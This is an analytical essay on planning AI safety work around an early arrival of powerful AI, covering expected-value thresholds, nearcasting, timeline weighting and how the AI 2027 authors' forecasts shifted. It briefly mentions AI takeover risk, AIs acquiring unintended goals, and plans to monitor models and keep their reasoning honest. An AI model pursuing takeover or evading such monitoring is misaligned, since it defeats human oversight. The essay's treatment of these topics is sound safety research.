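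### What counts against acceptance itself

Yudkowsky's complaint about leaving reality is an objection to belief, so it applies to the planner only if she has drifted from accepting the premise to believing it. But he could fairly say that this drift is hard to notice in oneself, and that someone who starts by accepting a premise is likely to end up believing it. Nobody has tested this on people who plan for unlikely AI scenarios. The nearest evidence is the modest shifts among the law students and debaters.

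The argument from repetition applies whether the planner believes her premises or only accepts them, because three independent premises at 0.3 each have a joint credence of 0.027. But if she only accepts them, she can list them, multiply their credences, and drop one. A planner who believes the first premise won't list it, because she takes it to be a fact.

His other points count against acceptance directly. A planner with accurate credences would still waste her effort if survival depended on general preparation, choose badly if she overestimated her scheme's chances, and do damage if the scheme was harmful. But each objection is that she has set H too low, set c or G too high, or left out a loss, not that acceptance is wrong in principle. Someone who disagrees about the figures could accept Yudkowsky's reasoning and still plan on the premise.

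The planner also differs from the imagined reader, who assumes that things will go better than he expects, because her premise is frightening. She assumes that powerful AI will come sooner than she expects, so she is less likely to have adopted the premise for relief. An early date might still flatter her by making her present work seem decisive, and once she has accepted the premise, she will face plenty of unpleasant facts that she would like to assume away.

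Several of Ladish's readers worried about slipping into belief. One thought that people who focus on outs for emotional reasons would find it harder to see the world accurately, and another asked whether Ladish's phrase was a way of resisting an emotional change that was due. A more sympathetic reader described going through something like mourning in 2017 and then not wanting that mood during daily work. This reader expected many people to work better by thinking about outs day to day, but after they had absorbed Yudkowsky's warning. That order is probably right, since Babcock's participants were similarly helped by reading the file before they learned their side.

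### Premises in recent plans

People still use Ladish's phrase. *FAQ*, a post from August 2026, uses it to defend research on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of human eggs, sperm or embryos, as a way to produce people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. The post concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, because the children would grow up too late, but argues that it is still an out worth playing to.

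Its argument accounts for how likely the scenario is. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, and that it will kill everyone unless somebody has made the world safe first. The chance that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. So work that makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 lowers the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. If the annual chance is 10%, the reduction is about 1 point.

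The planner can use the same formula. Her 15% chance of the early date within two years corresponds to about 7.8% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the ten-year gain would be about 2.2 points. At 20% a year it would be about 0.01 points, so the case for this out depends heavily on a figure that forecasters disagree about. The calculation also assumes that reprogenetics works and that the people it produces go on to make the world safe. If the chance of both is 30%, the 2.2 points become about 0.65. *FAQ* makes a similar point about the rival approach of enhancing adults, observing that the lack of a clear path multiplies down the odds of success.

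Plans for early dates also accumulate other assumptions. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post about how AI companies should prepare if powerful AI comes soon, noted that its plan assumes governments won't react in time and that technical tools will be the main ones available. The commenter thought the first assumption reasonable, but it leaves out work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or to act usefully if it did.

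*Foundational beliefs* (2026) criticises plans that make the opposite assumption, that governments will take the lead by regulating or even nationalising AI companies. It cites a recent conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a reason to doubt this, and says too many people plan around an idealised government instead of the one they have. A plan can reasonably start from either assumption. But a team whose technical strategy relies on governments staying out, and whose policy strategy relies on their stepping in, needs to notice that at most one of those assumptions can be true.

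Suppose the planner's strategy works only if the early date is real, existing safety techniques are good enough, and a leading company applies them properly. She gives the first premise a probability of 15%, the second 30% given the first, and the third 50% given both, so the probability that all three hold is 2.25%. If rival work is worth 1 at a later date and nothing at the early one, her strategy has to be worth about 38 when all three premises hold, because 0.0225 × 38 is about 0.85. Her usual threshold of 5.67 is still correct if her G already allows for the chance that the techniques fail or the company ignores them. If she estimated G by imagining the strategy going well, she has accepted the second and third premises without counting their probabilities.

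## Planning on short AI timelines

The planner is hypothetical, but several people who work on AI safety have explained in print why they plan around early dates. A few of them have also published forecasts for years, so anyone can check how their opinions changed while they planned around an early date.

### Assuming the date

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about AI on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky had found it hard to recommend anything, because an action that helps if AI develops one way can do harm if it develops another way, so he assumed a specific setting to get questions he could answer.

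His nearcast features Magma, an imaginary company with good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months of safety work without a less careful rival overtaking it. He asks what Magma should do with that time.

Karnofsky accepts the premise without believing it, and he gives several reasons. A near scenario is the easiest to picture in detail. It may also have the most at stake, because people would have the least time to react and would gain the most from having thought ahead. And if nearcasters repeat the exercise every few years, they can compare their answers and perhaps learn from the differences. He says the premise implies a more abrupt jump to a transformed world than he thinks likely.

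He also warned readers that, to avoid a caveat in every line, he would write that the alignment problem is difficult when he meant that it is difficult in the scenario he found easiest to picture. But the warning comes in the first post of a series, so someone who starts with a later post may see only the unqualified claim, much as many readers saw only "business as usual" in papers on RCP8.5.

Two researchers who extended the Magma scenario estimated how much doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would change that risk. One estimated a relative change of 3% and the other 0.4%. Sharing a scenario evidently doesn't settle the value of G, since their estimates differed more than sevenfold.

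In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what AI companies should do if AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. He imagined a company telling him that it fully believed in that date, would carry out his plan and would accept no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn more or less believed the premise himself, rather than just adopting it as a lawyer might adopt a client's. He gave that date as his median, and asked readers who expected AI later to treat it as at least 10% likely. By the (1 − c)/c test, someone at 50% should choose work aimed at the early date if it would do more good than the alternative, while someone at 10% would need it to do nine times as much. A written plan takes little effort, though, so a reader at 10% could reasonably want one too.

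Hobbhahn also assumed that alignment methods would see no major breakthrough and that no developer would be willing to stop racing, and he described both premises as conservative. The first works like the builder's top quotes, because a plan that succeeds with today's methods will also succeed with better ones. The second is different because his plan assigns nobody to persuade developers to slow down, even if someone could.

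Hobbhahn's plan puts the most urgent measures in a first layer, including keeping a model's written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring the model closely, and protecting it from theft. Fundamental research comes in a second layer, because he thought it too risky to rely on solving the fundamental problems in two or three years. He wrote that any plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter doubted that he meant this literally, since readable reasoning and good monitoring might well be enough for the first AI that speeds up alignment research. Hobbhahn replied that it would be more accurate to say that leaving something out exceeded the risk he was willing to take, which is a reason for precaution rather than a prediction of catastrophe.

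### Weighting the dates instead

A planner who doesn't want to rely on a single date can give each period a weight. Trevor Levin does this in a 2026 post on Multiplier, using the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes the degree would make her 40% more effective every year until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that.

If she plans on a single date, say the end of 2033, the two options are tied. Without the degree she works for seven years, and with it she works for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without it. Levin thinks she should instead ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, and how much she could influence those decisions in each period.

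| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The 15% in the first row is a share of important decisions, not a credence. Levin got the shares from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who at the time gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028. The 15% is lower, presumably because Greenblatt expects many important decisions to come after that point. A planner who put 25% in the first row and shrank the other shares to fit would give the early period a weight of 59% instead of 44%.

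On the shares alone, the degree is worth taking, because the student gives up the 15% before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% between 2029 and 2036, which is 18%. After accounting for leverage, she gives up 44% and gains 17%, so she should start work now. A degree that more than doubled her effectiveness would still be worth taking. But if she reasoned from the early date as a premise, she would turn down even a degree that made her ten times as effective, because her plan would include no later years in which to use it.

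Still, 56% of the total weight lies outside the early period. Levin's calculation is a reason to do far more early-date work than the 15% suggests, but it doesn't justify basing all of a team's plans on the early date. He doubts that the AI safety field's current mix of work is especially far from what his weights imply.

The multipliers are the weak part of this calculation. Levin adapted them from a 2024 survey of staff at the funder Coefficient Giving on a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". With an early multiplier of 1 instead of 3, the early period would get about 20% of the weight. It would get half the weight with a multiplier of 3.9 and nine tenths with a multiplier of 35. Someone who plans only on the early date is in effect using a multiplier far above any that Levin suggests.

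### Focus or breadth

Greenblatt thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines, and he keeps his credences separate from his views about leverage. Early in 2026 he put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks work aimed at short timelines does more good because fewer people are working on the problem now, it is easier to aim at a world that has changed little, and short timelines are more dangerous. To be worth choosing at 25%, that work has to do three times as much good if timelines are short as the alternative does if they are not. The threshold is lower if the work also helps at later dates, as he expects.

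His remaining reason, which was also part of Karnofsky's case, is that people reason better about a near and concrete situation than about a distant one. If so, the premise would improve the planner's work whether or not the early date is right. The same concreteness might also make the early date feel more likely than it is. Neither Greenblatt nor Karnofsky offers data on this.

One reader objected that AI companies reason the same way. They say that powerful AI could come soon and that they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then they advance the frontier. Someone replied that the companies would do this with or without the argument. That may be true of the companies, but it is less obviously true of the researchers and funders who decide whether to support them. If their support does bring dangerous systems closer, the expected-value calculation should include that loss.

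The philosopher Toby Ord draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. He thinks well-informed people disagree so much about timelines that nobody should have a narrow forecast. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He compares a minister who plans only for a late date, because experts can't rule one out, to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Planning only for an early date would likewise ignore the chance of a late one.

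Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner than that, so the book keeps 80% of its value. It would have no value to someone who planned as if AI will arrive early. Work that pays off only if AI arrives within five years is better than the book if, when it pays off, it does more than four times as much good as the book would. Ord accepts that this is sometimes true, because the field is so neglected now. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

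He also distinguishes hedging against an early date from betting on it. Levin's weights are a hedge because they give the early period more than its share of attention but leave most attention for other periods. Ord suspects that the AI safety community has gone beyond hedging, but says he isn't sure because nobody has a full picture of what everyone is working on. Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points and differs mainly over the numbers. For work that is useful only within five years, Ord's 20% requires a ratio of 4 and Greenblatt's 50% requires a ratio of 1, although they aren't forecasting quite the same event.

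Forethought adds that the answer depends on a person's work. It rates the future that planners would protect in its 2035 scenario as 30–50% more valuable than the one in its 2027 scenario, mainly because an early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely. But it finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would reduce takeover risk more in the 2027 scenario, by enough to make up the difference.

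Funders are in a different position because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Forethought also notes that the effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 6 between 2027 and 2035. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought thinks leverage is highest when AI research takes more than ten years to automate. An organisation that plans all of this work around one date is probably using the wrong date for some of its staff.

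### One scenario, several forecasts

In April 2025 a small group, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and has published forecasts since 2018. His colleague Eli Lifland presents those forecasts alongside his own in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

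The year in the title of *AI 2027* began as a belief. When the team started its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By the time the story came out, his median was 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, another member of the team wrote, "Do we really think things will move this fast? Sort of no." The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

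The most likely year in a forecast can be much earlier than the median year. In one of Kokotajlo's later forecasts, which Ord discusses, the most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He spread the remaining probability thinly over decades.

For the other authors, 2027 was closer to a working premise. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the story, estimates when a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than AGI, will arrive. Lifland's median was 2030, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch's was 2033. One co-author later explained that the others had found 2027 plausible enough that they were happy to help. He thought a scenario's year was fine if it fell roughly between a forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster was open about it. So he set a lower limit on what he would accept, as Alston's football captain does.

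In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. He recalled putting the chance that AIs would end up with the goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

Many readers took the story as a forecast anyway. When the team published later dates at the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its prediction. According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers compared the year the team had considered most likely in 2025, which was 2027, with a median or a model output from 2026. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the change looked like nearly four years when measured from 2027.

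### Medians that moved both ways

The table shows both men's median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
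| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than he had expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Both: the team's own forecasting models |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to a model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
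| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

During 2025 both men moved their forecasts away from 2027, the year in the title of their best-known work, partly because they had published enough detail for others to criticize. After a critic who writes as titotal went through their forecasting model, the team admitted several mistakes and dropped one argument for faster growth. The planner won't get this kind of criticism unless she publishes her own figures.

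In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also tested the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. A different way of averaging gave 75% or 84%, but they thought it a worse guide and led with 65%, which suggests they were not protecting a premise. By August they put the pace at 70–90% of the prediction.

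In April they moved their timelines earlier, partly because of measurements, such as new models completing longer coding tasks than the old trend implied, and partly because of judgements. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the cut alone brings his date forward by about six months, a third of his total move. He may well have been right, but someone who works with the early scenario every day is likely to be easily impressed by signs of it.

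Some of these forecasters also defer to one another, so a recruit who reads them all and finds that they roughly agree has heard fewer independent opinions than she thinks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for AI's usefulness to programmers than the surveys suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Levin, too, relies largely on Greenblatt's forecasts. Greenblatt says he usually reports figures close to his own unadjusted view so that people don't end up deferring to each other in a circle.

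### The November update

In August 2026 the team still disagreed about when AI would be able to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. This is a harder milestone, so Lifland's forecast had moved at least two years earlier. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

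Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined set of tests at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. By that estimate, AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), a pace the scenario reaches five months later.

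Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive, had given such a speed-up by November a chance of less than 4%. How far a forecaster should update depends on how often METR's method would report such a speed-up by mistake. Suppose it would report one 80% of the time if the speed-up was real. If it would also report one 10% of the time when the speed-up wasn't real, a credence of 4% should rise to 25%. If that error rate is 2%, the credence should rise to about 63%. Two honest readers who assume different error rates could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same report. The team also concluded that its model was wrong somewhere, which is a reason to start above 4%.

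Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but then decided that people were changing their minds too quickly. He points out that the report is about automating AI research, not whether superintelligence would soon follow. This doesn't affect the planner, whose early date is only about AI research. His other objection is relevant to the planner, since he thinks more computing power for experiments may explain much of the speed-up. If AI accounted for half of the speed-up instead of 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be a factor of about 1.45.

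### Looking for drift

The forecasts show that people can work from an early date and still revise their credences. In the nine months after the story associated him with 2027, Kokotajlo's median moved later, to the end of 2030, and it moved earlier again when the evidence changed. Both men gave reasons for most of their revisions, and other people could check many of those reasons. Van Vuuren's team had also written down where RCP8.5 stood among other scenarios, but the AI 2027 team repeated the exercise every few months, which is close to the betting test with the first price written down.

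But a forecast can move away from a premise and still be affected by drift towards it. Suppose the evidence at the start of 2026 supported a median of 2033. Kokotajlo's move to the end of 2030 would then have been in the right direction but two years too small, and his published forecasts would be the same as they are now.

Lifland's forecasts come closest to showing drift. His median fell from 2038 to 2031 during the fifteen months the team spent writing the scenario. He doesn't remember why he moved in mid-2024 but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He may have learned from their arguments, or their company may just have made an early date feel normal. In 2021 he had discounted the opinions of people drawn to AI safety because he assumed they lean towards short timelines, but by 2024 he was surrounded by them. He later moved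 back to 2033 and 2035, which suggests that the 2024 shift wasn't permanent.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need a comparison group of forecasters who never worked on an early scenario. Ord mentions a rough candidate, the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Lifland's long-run move towards earlier dates was therefore common. But Metaculus users choose to take part, and many of them probably read the same posts as Lifland.

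The reactions to METR's report help a little more. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) also moves strongly towards shorter timelines. He works at Forethought, which had argued in January that short timelines aren't obviously where people can do the most good, so he had no premise of short timelines to protect. Greenblatt, who does favour short timelines, had already changed his forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to much faster progress. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists others who changed their minds, as well as many sceptics. When people with different commitments move in the same direction, the evidence is probably the reason. Their agreement doesn't show whether the AI 2027 team moved further than it would have without its scenario.

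The published figures are also all credences, so we can't tell from them whether someone has come to take a date for granted. Other statements contain hints of that. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI". Planning his finances around his median was reasonable at 50%, though it would leave him with less to live on if AGI came later. After the November update he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. People can fear something they think is only possible, but sadness and anger fit better with a belief that it is going to happen. By then he also had evidence for that belief.

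The planner's 15% may be out of date for the same reason. Suppose she trusts METR's report enough to raise her credence in the early date to 60%. Work X then needs to do only two thirds as much good as work Y, and she no longer needs leverage to justify her premise. A colleague who had drifted to 60% by 2025, without any such evidence, would now have the same credence and might feel vindicated. Only their written records from the time could show which of them had drifted.
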